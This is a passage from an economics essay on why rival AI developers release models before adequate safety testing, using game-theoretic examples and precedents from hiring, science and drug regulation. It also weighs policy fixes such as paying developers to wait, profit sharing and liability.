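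The extendable ending produced slightly higher revenue, and the item went slightly more often to the player who valued it most. It also made early bids more informative. Once players had some experience, the price before the late stage was more than 90 percent of the final price, compared with less than half under a fixed ending where late bids reliably went through. Players made about as many bids under each rule, so the extensions did not lead to endless bidding. The auctions had two bidders and small stakes, so the revenue gains may not carry over to real sites, but the effect on timing probably does, because the same pattern appeared on eBay and Amazon.

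### Credit for coming second

Scientists compete to publish first, and if a team spends another month checking its work, a rival may announce the result first. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this competition in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field suits the question because researchers deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public database, with standard measures of quality, such as how much detail the data show.

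In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how prominently its structure would be published. The most promising proteins attracted more competing teams, who finished sooner and produced lower-quality structures. Promising proteins might also be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked at large publicly funded projects whose staff depended less on publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker in those projects, which suggests that competition was a cause.

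Scientists who come second lose less than many of them fear. In *Scooped!*, the same economists compared teams that had worked on the same structure without knowing who would finish first. The losing teams were about 2.5 percent less likely to publish and 18 percent less likely to appear in a leading journal, and their papers received about 20 percent fewer citations. Structural biologists they surveyed expected a larger penalty. Some of the hurry may therefore come from overestimating what a team loses by waiting.

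Some journals have also reduced the actual penalty for publishing second. In 2018 *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider a study that confirms or extends a rival's findings if the team submits it within six months of the rival's publication. Its editors do not count the rival's paper against the study's novelty. The journals of EMBO, a European organization of life scientists, do not reject a paper because a competing one comes out while it is under review. The six-month rule relieves more time pressure because it also covers teams that are still finishing their experiments when the rival's paper comes out. There is little evidence yet on whether researchers take more care as a result. Journals also can't make other scientists cite the second paper as often as the first.

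## Why rival developers release too soon, and how this differs from early hiring

An AI developer deciding whether to delay a release has to weigh what it would gain by being first against the harm that more testing would prevent. Its decision also depends on how much of that harm it would have to pay for. A simple game with two developers shows when a developer does better by releasing early, and when it would prefer to wait if it could be sure that its rival was waiting too.

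### A game with two developers

Two developers have finished training equally good AI models. Each can release its model now or spend several more weeks testing it. The market is worth V in profit. The first to release gets a share s of the market, which is more than half, and its rival gets the rest. If they release at the same time, they get half each.

An untested model has a chance p0 of causing harm that costs D. Testing lowers that chance to p1. The developer bears only a fraction k of the cost, for example through lawsuits and lost business, and the public bears the rest.

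Suppose that the rival waits. The developer can then expect to earn:

- V/2 − k·p1·D if it also waits
- s·V − k·p0·D if it releases early

Waiting is at least as good as releasing early if

(s − 1/2)V ≤ k(p0 − p1)D.

The left side is the extra profit from being first. The right side is the developer's part of the harm that testing prevents.

Suppose that the rival releases early. The developer expects (1 − s)V − k·p1·D if it waits and V/2 − k·p0·D if it releases early too. Releasing early still adds s − 1/2 to its market share, because the developer avoids coming second. The condition for releasing early is therefore the same as before, so the developer can decide without guessing what its rival will do.

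In a market worth $10 billion, a developer might gain $1 billion by releasing first and getting 60 percent of the market instead of half. If its system could cause $200 billion of harm, and testing would make that harm one percentage point less likely, testing would prevent $2 billion of harm on average. But a developer that bears a quarter of the harm would save only $0.5 billion by testing, which is less than the $1 billion it hopes to gain, so it releases early. That $1 billion would come from its rival, so society gets nothing in exchange for the extra $2 billion of expected harm.

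If testing lowers the chance of harm from 2 percent to 1 percent, the developer's expected profit is:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer waits | $4.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Developer releases early | $5.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

A developer earns $0.5 billion more by releasing early, whether its rival waits or not. Both therefore release early and earn $4 billion each, although they would have earned $4.5 billion each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer would be willing to wait if it bore half the harm instead of a quarter, if the first to release got only 55 percent of the market, or if somebody paid it $0.5 billion to wait.

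The game leaves out the sales both developers lose and the benefits users miss during a delay. Including them would make waiting less attractive to developers and less valuable to society.

### When both developers fear the same catastrophe

So far, we have assumed that each developer suffers only from harm caused by its own model. But some disasters would hurt both developers, whichever model caused them. Testing one model may also do little good while an untested one is on the market, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack, for example, can pick whichever model has weaker safeguards.

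Suppose that the market is the same as before, and that the chance of such a catastrophe is 1 percent if both developers wait and 2 percent if either releases early. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, of which each developer would bear $250 billion. A company like Anthropic could conceivably lose that much, since even pessimistic forecasts valued it at more than $600 billion before its stock market listing.

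| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer waits | $2.5 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| Developer releases early | $1.0 billion | $0 |

If the rival waits, waiting saves the developer $2.5 billion in expected losses, which is more than the $1 billion it would gain by being first. If the rival releases early, waiting saves the developer nothing, so it should release early too. Both waiting and both releasing early are therefore stable outcomes.

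In this game, the developer should wait if it thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that its rival will. If the two can convince each other that they are waiting, neither has a reason to release early. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a developer earns an extra $0.5 billion by releasing early even if it is certain that its rival will wait, so a promise to wait does little unless a penalty or payment backs it.

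A shared catastrophe does not always produce two stable outcomes. Let testing reduce the chance of catastrophe by a if the rival waits and by a smaller amount, b, if it does not. Both outcomes are stable only if the gain from being first lies between the two savings:

k·b·D ≤ (s − 1/2)V ≤ k·a·D.

If each model could cause the catastrophe independently, with a 2 percent chance if untested and a 1 percent chance if tested, a developer's best choice would hardly ever depend on its rival's. Testing would lower the overall risk by 0.99 percentage points if the rival also tested (a) and by 0.98 points if it did not (b). Assurance that the rival will test matters most when one untested release would cancel most of the benefit of the other developer's testing.

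Public statements don't reveal which game the developers think they are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from Davos in January 2026. When asked if he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Both answers fit either game, because developers in both would rather see everyone wait than everyone rush. The games differ in whether developers would still wait once they knew that their rivals were waiting.

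A month later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when safety measures fell behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued (Qi, 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*). A developer that expected its rivals to rush would reason this way about a shared catastrophe.

The same two developers may also move from one situation to the other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies keep improving their technology until they decide to stop, and the danger depends on how advanced the leading company's technology is. While the danger is small relative to the profit from continuing, each company continues whatever its rival does. Once the danger is large enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does.

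### When developers can watch and respond

Developers release models repeatedly, and each can react to what the other has done. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

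In one of their examples, a company at full speed advances twice as fast as safety research. Each step forward raises its own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. Compared with keeping pace with safety research, racing for a year gains half a step, so a company's profit grows faster by 1.0 a year if it races alone but by only 0.5 if both race. These two numbers divide the possible levels of danger into three ranges:

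| Danger while racing, as a yearly rate | What can last |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

In the middle range of danger, both companies would be better off slowing down together, but neither wants to slow down while the other races. At a danger of 0.9, a company with a small lead earns about 1.5 percent less if it slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing than if it races all along.

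The prisoner's dilemma disappears in this game. Whenever both companies prefer pacing to racing, they can keep it up, because a company that speeds up sets off a race and loses the benefit of its rival's restraint. Assurance can therefore be enough when companies interact repeatedly, even where it would not be enough for a single release decision. This works only if each company learns quickly what the other is doing, which secret progress makes harder. When the danger is low, both companies prefer to race, so an agreement that served only their interests would not slow them down. The public might still want them to slow down, since the game includes only the companies' losses from a disaster.

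A larger danger makes restraint easier to sustain here, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that the worse the catastrophe would be, the wider the range of cases in which players race even though they expect to end up worse off. The catastrophe would hit a player whether or not it had joined the race, so its severity doesn't affect the player's decision. The two results differ mainly over whether holding back changes what the rival does. A larger danger gives a player a reason to stop if the rival would then hold back too, but not if the rival will create the same danger anyway.

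### Where other economic models disagree

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that companies may race at an expected loss. In their model, companies compete to be first to build AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each divides its limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of companies, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also affect companies outside the race, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

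Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, however, it can make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that if one company can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, such a commitment would not slow the rival, whose best choice is to release early either way.

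Fear of a rival can lead a company to rush its release even when no single catastrophe threatens both companies. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two companies that each choose between releasing at once and testing first. A company that releases at once learns whether its model is safe and withdraws it if it isn't. If the model is safe, the company keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

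Suppose, for example, that tests catch every unsafe model and that a model has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. Suppose also that a safe model with the market to itself earns $10 billion per period, while an unsafe one costs its developer $10 billion. A company that releases alone in the first period expects to lose $1 billion that period. If both companies release, they share the market, and each expects to lose $0.5 billion.

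Being first pays off later only if both models are safe. If the first company then keeps 80 percent of the market, it earns $3 billion more than it would from an equal split. When the two models' flaws are unrelated, both are safe about 20 percent of the time, so being first is worth about $0.6 billion on average. That covers the $0.5 billion loss from releasing early when the other company does too, but not the $1 billion loss when the other waits, so each company releases early only if it expects the other to. If the models share all their flaws, both are safe 45 percent of the time and being first is worth $1.35 billion. Each company then releases early no matter what the other does, so similar models make a rush more likely.

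Choi and his co-authors also find that competition can make companies release too late. If tests are poor and the two companies' models are similar, each company wants its rival to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Fewer companies then release early than would be best for the two together.

These distortions appear only when an immediate release would lose money on average. If the possible gain and loss are equal, this happens only when more than half of models are unsafe. If a company could lose 19 times as much as it could earn, the threshold falls to 5 percent. When the risk is below the threshold, companies release immediately even if they coordinate, so competition is not the cause.

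Choi and colleagues calculate how much of the harm a developer with no rivals should pay for. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it receives only part of the benefit. If users gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the developer should bear a quarter of the harm, the same fraction as in the worked example above. The right liability for a monopolist may therefore be too low to stop two competitors from rushing.

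In Qi's game, a product improves quickly at first and then more slowly, and the first of two companies to release gets the larger share of the market. Suppose the product reaches 63 percent of its potential after one year and 86 percent after two, and companies discount future profit by 10 percent a year. By Qi's equations, a company without rivals would release after about 29 months. If it had a rival and the first to release got 60 percent of the market, the first release would come after less than nine months. Even if the first to release got only 55 percent, that release would come after about a year.

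The equations point to one early release and one late one, although Qi concludes that both companies release early. Releasing at nine months and getting 60 percent of the market is worth as much as releasing a better product 20 months later and getting 40 percent. A company that expected only half the market from the early release would therefore do better to release later.

Qi also argues that a mandatory waiting period makes products worse. If developers must stop work on a model when they announce it and then wait three months, they will announce it three months earlier to keep their place in line, so the model will come out on the same date but less finished. This argument assumes a ban on further work during the wait. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both used their delays to change their safeguards. Qi prefers a minimum standard that a model has to meet before release, because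 a developer cannot satisfy it by stopping work early.

Companies in Qi's game learn nothing from a rival's release, so Qi never finds the excessive waiting that Choi and his co-authors describe. In practice, a developer can check its own model for flaws newly discovered in a rival's. But it would have to expect to learn a lot to give up an early lead, so waiting for others to go first is probably less common than releasing too soon.

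Rivals can also make each other hurry by leaving less time for checks. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) describes trading firms that compete for scarce opportunities. Each firm decides in advance whether to check its trades for risk. Checking improves its choices but takes time. Firms that skip the checks take opportunities sooner, so firms that still check lose more trades and become more inclined to skip checks too. The market can settle with most firms checking or with most firms rushing. A rush is more likely in a booming market, where each missed trade costs more.

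Pay inside the firms adds to the problem. Traders need bonuses to search hard for good trades, but the same bonuses tempt them to avoid checks that might stop a trade. The temptation grows when rivals are fast. Bouvard and Lee show that it can sustain a rush even if the checks take no time. An AI company that rewards its product teams for launches could have a similar problem, and faster tests alone would not solve it. For financial firms, Bouvard and Lee recommend standards for each firm's risk controls and pay, along with measures that help firms coordinate.

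### How close the comparison with hiring is

Waiting improves information in both settings, but in hiring much of that information comes without extra effort. A law student gets another semester of grades, and a football team plays its remaining games. An AI developer has to do the testing, and it learns little about safety if it spends the delay on other work. It also learns some things only by releasing a model, whereas a hospital that hires one candidate early learns nothing about the others. A common release date would therefore help less in AI unless developers also agreed on what to do before it.

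AI developers fear preemption much as hospitals do, but they can recover from it more easily. A hospital that loses a candidate to a competitor has usually lost them for good, while Anthropic's share of business customers rose even after its 19 days without its best model. Choi and his co-authors give several reasons why being first might still have lasting value. Early users supply data that improves the model, customers build their work around it and find it costly to switch, and a developer with better models of its own can build the next generation faster. The last advantage starts with internal deployment, so a rule about public release dates would not remove it.

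Weak AI developers and weak employers have different reasons to hurry. Weak employers hired early for a chance at a future star. Releasing a mediocre AI model early does not make it better, though it may win some customers before a stronger model appears. A weaker developer gains more by continuing to work while the leader waits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the company that is behind races until it has caught up, and the leader decides whether to allow this. Weaker developers might therefore welcome a pause that applied only to the most capable models, while weak employers had reason to oppose any effective delay in hiring.

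The right to back out worked well in hiring because a later deal could repair most of the damage from an early one. In AI, customers who can leave at short notice can undo a developer's early lead, much as applicants could resign from a job they had accepted early, but nobody can undo a cyberattack or recall a model whose files anyone can download. Choi and his co-authors assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe model before it does any more harm. That assumption fits a model running on the developer's own computers much better than one whose files the developer has released.

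Frontier AI development also has far fewer participants than most hiring markets. More than 150 gastroenterology programs hired fellows, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. In this respect, these companies are closer to the football bowls, which managed to reorganize by contract. But each member of a small group matters more, so one leading developer that refuses to wait can take a large part of the market or create the whole danger by itself.

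The most important difference is harm to outsiders. Early hiring mainly hurt employers and candidates, so rules that served them usually served everyone. In the worked example, the developer bears only a quarter of the harm. If a delay also cost each developer $0.7 billion in sales that neither ever recovered, the two would jointly prefer to release early, because waiting would save each of them only $0.5 billion. As long as users lost little by waiting, the delay would still be better for society, because it would prevent $2 billion of harm for each model. Letting developers do what they jointly prefer is therefore not enough. Somebody also has to represent the people who bear the rest of the harm, through liability, regulation or a seat in the negotiations.

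Unlike hiring, AI has no two-sided match for a clearinghouse to make. A candidate can take only one job, but a business can buy from several AI developers at once, and one developer can serve millions of customers. Rules that strengthened candidates worked so well because a hospital needed a candidate's consent to hire early, whereas a developer can release a model without anyone's consent. The hiring reforms that could carry over are those that make an early move less valuable, such as a common date or a right to switch later.

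### What would count as an exploding offer in AI

Customers can usually sign up for a product a month after its launch on similar terms, so an ordinary launch is not an exploding offer. An offer puts the same pressure on a developer only if it expires before the tests are finished and the developer cannot easily win the business back afterward. Three hypothetical cases come close to meeting both conditions.

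A large customer might tell a developer to supply its new model by March 1 or lose a three-year contract to a rival. If the customer could leave the rival after a month, losing the contract at first would matter much less. The contract could also allow the developer to deliver an older model first and replace it when the new one has passed its tests. The developer would then keep the customer without rushing.

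A financing deadline can create time pressure even without a rival. An investor might promise $5 billion if a model is on sale by the end of the quarter. Even a developer with a comfortable lead would have a reason to cut its testing short. The investor could instead tie the money to completing tests, or extend the deadline automatically when an outside evaluator finds a serious problem, much as Amazon's auctions stayed open after a late bid. The investor would still need protection against a developer that used safety as an excuse for ordinary delays.

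Government tenders may be the closest match to early hiring. An agency might accept bids only for models available on a certain day and then buy from the winner for five years. Like a hospital with one position, it would have only one place to fill, and a developer that missed the date would be shut out for those five years. The agency could remove much of the pressure by letting bidders enter a model still in testing and paying only once it passed. It could also reopen the competition after a year instead of five. A large buyer can make either change by itself, without an agreement among developers.

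## Paying developers to wait

A buyer can move a bad deadline, but a developer that waits may still lose out to rivals that release first. Someone could compensate the developer for that loss. The commitment must specify the amount, the payer and the conditions in advance, because a developer that can only hope for payment has little reason to slow down.

### How much is enough

In the game with two developers, the smallest payment that makes waiting worthwhile, T, is the extra profit from being first minus what the developer saves because testing makes harm less likely:

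T = (s − 1/2)V − k(p0 − p1)D.

In the worked example, the payment to each developer is $1 billion minus $0.5 billion, or $0.5 billion, whatever its rival does. Paying both developers costs $1 billion and prevents $4 billion of expected harm.

The payment rises quickly as the advantage of being first grows. If the first to release got 70 percent of the market instead of 60, T would be $1.5 billion. The payment would also have to cover any sales permanently lost to the delay.

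The more dangerous the model, the less a developer has to be paid to wait. If an untested release had a 3 percent rather than a 2 percent chance of causing harm, T would be zero, because the developer's share of the harm would outweigh its gain from being first. Payment therefore matters most before anyone knows what the tests will find. A developer that has discovered a serious fault already has a strong reason to wait, at least if it would have to pay for a quarter of the damage.

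When both developers fear the same catastrophe, a promise of payment may be enough to make them wait. In the example with a $1 trillion catastrophe, a developer that waits while its rival releases early ends up $1 billion worse off than if it had released too. If someone guarantees each developer $1 billion in that case only, waiting never leaves it worse off than releasing, so both wait and nobody collects the money. The same guarantee would fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gains by releasing early even if its rival waits.

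### Who could pay

Governments have the best reason to pay, because the public bears most of the harm. In the worked example, testing one model saves the public $1.5 billion, three times the payment. A government can also pay when both developers would rather rush, which no developer-financed arrangement can do.

Rivals could pay each other. Suppose they agree that a developer that releases early owes $0.6 billion to one that is still waiting. The expected profits become:

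| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer waits | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Developer releases early | $4.4 billion | $4.0 billion |

Each developer now does better by waiting, whatever the other does, and if both wait, neither pays the other. Each would sign the agreement, because it earns $4.5 billion with it and $4 billion without it. However, competition law may not allow payments between rivals, and developers won't sign if they would lose more in sales by delaying than they would save by reducing harm.

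A pooled industry fund suits delays that hit one company at a time. If five developers together expect about one delay a year, costing $500 million, each can pay in $100 million a year and draw on the fund when it is delayed. The fund spreads the cost but cannot reduce it, and a developer outside the fund can take the delayed member's customers without contributing anything.

Customers could lower the payment by promising not to switch for six weeks. If enough of them did, the first developer's market share might be only 55 percent, and T would be zero. But a business that keeps its promise gives up the better model, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer release. A few large buyers are more likely to manage this than thousands of small ones.

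An insurer that covers a developer's liability can charge less for a tested model because it expects $0.5 billion less in claims. The formula already includes that saving, so a lower premium doesn't close the remaining gap, though it may still help persuade a developer that underestimates its own risk. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends government support for AI insurance markets. Insurers could also sell the guarantee against a rival's early release, since a public launch is easy to verify.

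### Writing the contract

The payer has to verify that the model is finished, because a company could claim to be delaying an unfinished one for safety. The best check is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access. Before the paid wait begins, the evaluator would confirm that training is over and that the company has set aside computing capacity for a launch. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* already proposes auditors with this kind of access to check how companies use their computing power.

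Claims of loss are harder to check, because nobody can observe the sales a company would have made. The estimates of $370 million and $390 million for the two delays in the summer of 2026 rest on assumptions that a company's lawyers could easily replace with ones that produce higher figures. A fixed daily tariff avoids disputes over these assumptions. Half a billion dollars over six weeks is about $12 million a day. Fable 5 brought in roughly $20 million a day, so this tariff might have been too low for Anthropic, while a smaller developer would have made a profit on it. Tying the tariff to a company's audited sales in the previous year would suit companies of different sizes better, though the largest would then get the most.

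A generous tariff also gives investors a reason to found another frontier developer. In Gan's model, the catastrophe risk is 53 percent with two racing developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, because each newcomer makes the others race harder. A payer that attracted a fourth company could therefore lose part of the risk reduction it had paid for. Capping the total fund helps, because each new claimant then reduces what the others receive. The payer could also exclude companies that had no frontier model when it announced the scheme, much as fishing regulators excluded late entrants, but a cap without a cutoff date is fairer to newcomers. Excluding them would also strengthen the critics' warning, reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), that a slowdown could consolidate the largest developers' power just as others are catching up.

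Payments for avoiding harm can also lead companies to produce more of it. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) studied Russian chemical plants that could sell carbon credits for destroying waste gases. Once the plants could earn credits on additional gas, they produced more of it than ever before. Similarly, an AI developer that would be paid for weeks of delay after a bad test result might put less effort into safety before the test, though it would hardly spend billions training a model just to collect a payment of half a billion.

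The payer should pay the same amount for a standard testing period whatever the tests find. It should pay little or nothing for extra weeks spent fixing a serious fault, because liability already gives the developer a reason to wait. Where liability is weak, the payer may have to cover some of that time too. It should then pay only for a limited number of days a year, and only after an outside evaluator has found that the fault is real and that reasonable care would not have prevented it.

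The developer also has to believe that the money will come. The US Affordable Care Act promised to share health insurers' losses in the first three years of its new insurance markets, but Congress refused to provide the funds. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the insurers about $12 billion, but by then some of them had gone out of business. Companies' promises can be just as unreliable. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from an American advocacy group, recounts that OpenAI committed a fifth of its computing power to a safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later.

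Escrow stops the payer from withdrawing the money after an election or a bad quarter, and stops the developer from taking it and releasing early. An independent custodian receives the money before the wait begins and pays it out once the evaluator certifies that the developer has waited and done the tests.

### What medicine has tried

American drug regulation has compensated companies for lost time since 1984, mostly by extending their monopolies.

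| Rule | What the company does | What it gets | What the rule rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent-term restoration (1984) | Completes the trials and review that the law requires | Up to five more years of patent protection | Delay, by returning part of the lost time |
| Pediatric exclusivity (1997) | Tests a drug in children when the regulator asks | Six more months without generic competition | Extra testing |
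| Priority review voucher (2007) | Wins approval for a drug against a neglected disease | A faster review of another drug, or the right to sell that review | Speed |

Patent-term restoration is the closest precedent for a compensation commitment. It adds back half the time a drug spent in human trials and all the time the regulator spent reviewing it, minus any period in which the company was not diligent. A drug with six years of trials and one year of review gets four years back. The extension cannot exceed five years or leave more than 14 years of patent protection after approval. The formula uses recorded dates, so nobody has to estimate lost sales.

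The law restores only part of the patent life lost during trials, so longer trials still leave drug companies with less time under patent. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015) found that companies ran many more trials for advanced cancers, where results come quickly, than for early cancers or prevention. They attribute this partly to the lost patent life and partly to companies' impatience. Partial compensation for delay may likewise leave AI developers reluctant to run the slowest tests.

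Pediatric exclusivity rewards companies for studying a drug in children, whether or not the drug turns out to work in them. It has led to studies of more than 200 drugs, but the size of the reward has little to do with what the studies cost. Jennifer Li and colleagues (2007) calculated that, after trial costs, the extra six months of market exclusivity brought in anywhere from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million across nine drugs. A reward measured in time is worth most to the company with the largest sales, and taxpayers and patients cover the excess through higher drug prices.

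The voucher shortens the regulator's target for reviewing a drug from ten months to six. Companies have sold vouchers for between $67.5 million and $350 million. The evidence that vouchers lead to new drugs is weak. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2019) studied a later version for rare childhood diseases and found no increase in the number of drugs entering human trials, though drugs already in trials were more likely to advance. An AI voucher might let a developer that had waited on one model skip part of the wait on the next. That would make sense only if the standard wait were longer than testing required.

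Extra months of monopoly are worth a lot to a drug company because the law keeps generic copies off the market until those months end. No law keeps a rival from releasing a better AI model, so extra months at the end of a model's life would be worth little to its developer. Anyone compensating a developer for waiting would have to offer money, or something else that keeps its value after the model is outdated.

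### Sharing what the winner gets

A developer that owns part of its rival loses something when the rival loses. Suppose each developer owns a fraction c of the other. By releasing first, it gains (s − 1/2)V in profit, but its stake in the rival falls in value by c times as much. The payment it needs becomes

T = (1 − c)(s − 1/2)V − k(p0 − p1)D.

If each developer owns 20 percent of the other, T in the worked example drops from $0.5 billion to $0.3 billion. T reaches zero only when each owns half of the other, which would be close to a merger.

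Existing stakes are smaller, and in most cases only one company owns shares in the other. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes the large technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic as hedges on their own AI work. Google builds its own models and owns shares in Anthropic, so it loses a little on that investment when Gemini takes customers from Claude. Anthropic has no similar incentive to avoid taking customers from Google.

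Developers could also agree to share profits. In the example, the first to release makes $2 billion more than its rival before the costs of any harm. If it had to hand over a quarter of that difference, it would no longer gain by going first.

The best-known scheme of this kind is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI for the benefit of humanity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adapts the idea so that the company in second place receives a share, and calculates how large the share must be to prevent an early release that society would not want:

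S* = qD / (I + 2qD).

Here q is the chance of catastrophe, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each company, and I is the cost of deployment. If q is 10 percent, D is $1 trillion and I is $100 billion, the company in second place must get a third of the market. The required share approaches one half as the danger grows. At one half, neither company wants to spend the $100 billion, because it would earn as much by letting the other deploy. The paper treats some excess delay as acceptable because it protects against underestimating the danger, but users would also wait longer for a safe model.

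Gan's results suggest that partial sharing could substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the model, cutting the winner's share of the industry's value from a half to a quarter lowers that risk from 75 to 49 percent.

Whether a payment reduces the pressure to rush depends on who receives it. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 percent, then worth about $42.6 billion, and Altman suggested that every leading American developer contribute the same share (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). Such gifts may be good policy, but they do not change the pressure to rush. The remaining shareholders keep 95 percent of both the profit from being first and any losses, so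 whichever choice was more profitable before, releasing or waiting, still is.

Developers could share knowledge instead of money. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. But real companies would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read the published findings.

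A purchase guarantee is easier to arrange, because one large buyer can offer it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received money only for doses that met a set standard and that countries had requested. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020) report that more than 150 million children received the vaccines, though nobody knows how many would have received them without the pledge. A government could similarly promise to buy access to any frontier model that passes its tests within a year. At a profit margin of 50 percent, the government would have to buy $1 billion of services from a developer for the promise to be worth the $0.5 billion in the example.

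A guaranteed market share would work like a fishing quota. If each developer kept half the market regardless of its release date, s would be one half and being first would earn nothing extra. But assigning customers to developers, unlike dividing a catch, would force some people to use a worse model. A developer with assured customers would also have less reason to improve its model. A guaranteed share of government contracts would do less damage.

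### What people have proposed for AI

No publicly known scheme pays AI developers to wait, and the closest proposals from 2025 and 2026 pay for something else.

ARI proposed a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. The credit would cover $25 million of a $100 million testing program, but it would not compensate a developer for customers it might lose while the tests ran. In the worked example, that loss is a far larger obstacle than the cost of testing.

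*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes legal protection instead of money. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that opted in, and certified developers would no longer face tort claims when customers misused their models. If certification required the extra testing, the protection would reward developers for waiting. In the example, a developer that has tested its model still expects to pay $0.5 billion for harm, and full protection from that cost would be worth exactly as much as T. But the developer would then have no financial reason to reduce the danger further, so the public would depend entirely on the certifier. Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers, so it would be safer for the public than full protection but worth less to the developer.

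*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race (2026)* describes a voluntary intermediary that would help developers share computing power and data. For each deal, it would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting speedup, and it would spend the money on safety research. The fees form a pooled fund, but the fund pays nobody to wait, and the deals themselves bring powerful systems closer. *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* acknowledges that more deals could make matters worse if the funded research also improves capabilities.

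A developer might also cover its own costs during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests requiring developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Developers would keep earning money from existing models while new ones arrived more slowly. In an example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the share of computing power used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, while the share used for capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent. Revenue would rise by much less than the computing power serving customers, since a developer with nearly three times as much to sell would have to cut its prices. But even modest extra sales reduce the amount others have to pay the developer to wait.

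Safety research and customers compete for the same computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that shifting computing power from customers to safety research could cut the catastrophe risk from 75 to 51 percent, almost as much as the best tested rule that also slowed capability research. A developer that did this would give up current sales, so it would need more compensation.

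### Payment compared with liability

Paying a company not to endanger people resembles paying a factory not to poison a river. The money goes to wealthy shareholders, and a company that would have been careful anyway gets nothing unless the payer rewards everyone who waits. Payment also suggests that developers have a right to release untested models and that the public must buy that right from them.

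The reply is that T compensates a developer for its lost lead. A developer that waits alone loses customers to a less careful rival, so without compensation the market rewards the wrong company. *Noahpinion's 23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes a rule that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers. Paying developers to wait satisfies that rule, and $1 billion is a good price for preventing $4 billion of harm. This reply is convincing only where the public has no cheaper way to get the same delay. An agreement under which developers that release early pay those that wait, as in the table above, costs taxpayers nothing and avoids most of the objection.

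Liability is the obvious alternative. It raises k, the developer's share of the harm, until waiting pays for itself. Setting T to zero gives the share required:

k = (s − 1/2)V / ((p0 − p1)D).

In the worked example, that is one half. A government could also combine liability with payment, for example by raising k to three-eighths and paying $0.25 billion. Liability costs taxpayers little and keeps working after release, when a compensation contract has ended. It also discourages the companies that a payment might attract.

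Courts, however, act after the damage. A developer liable for half of a $200 billion disaster would owe $100 billion, which many could not pay, and a victim might spend years proving which model was responsible. A developer that expects to go bankrupt before paying it all will not count the full amount when it decides whether to wait.

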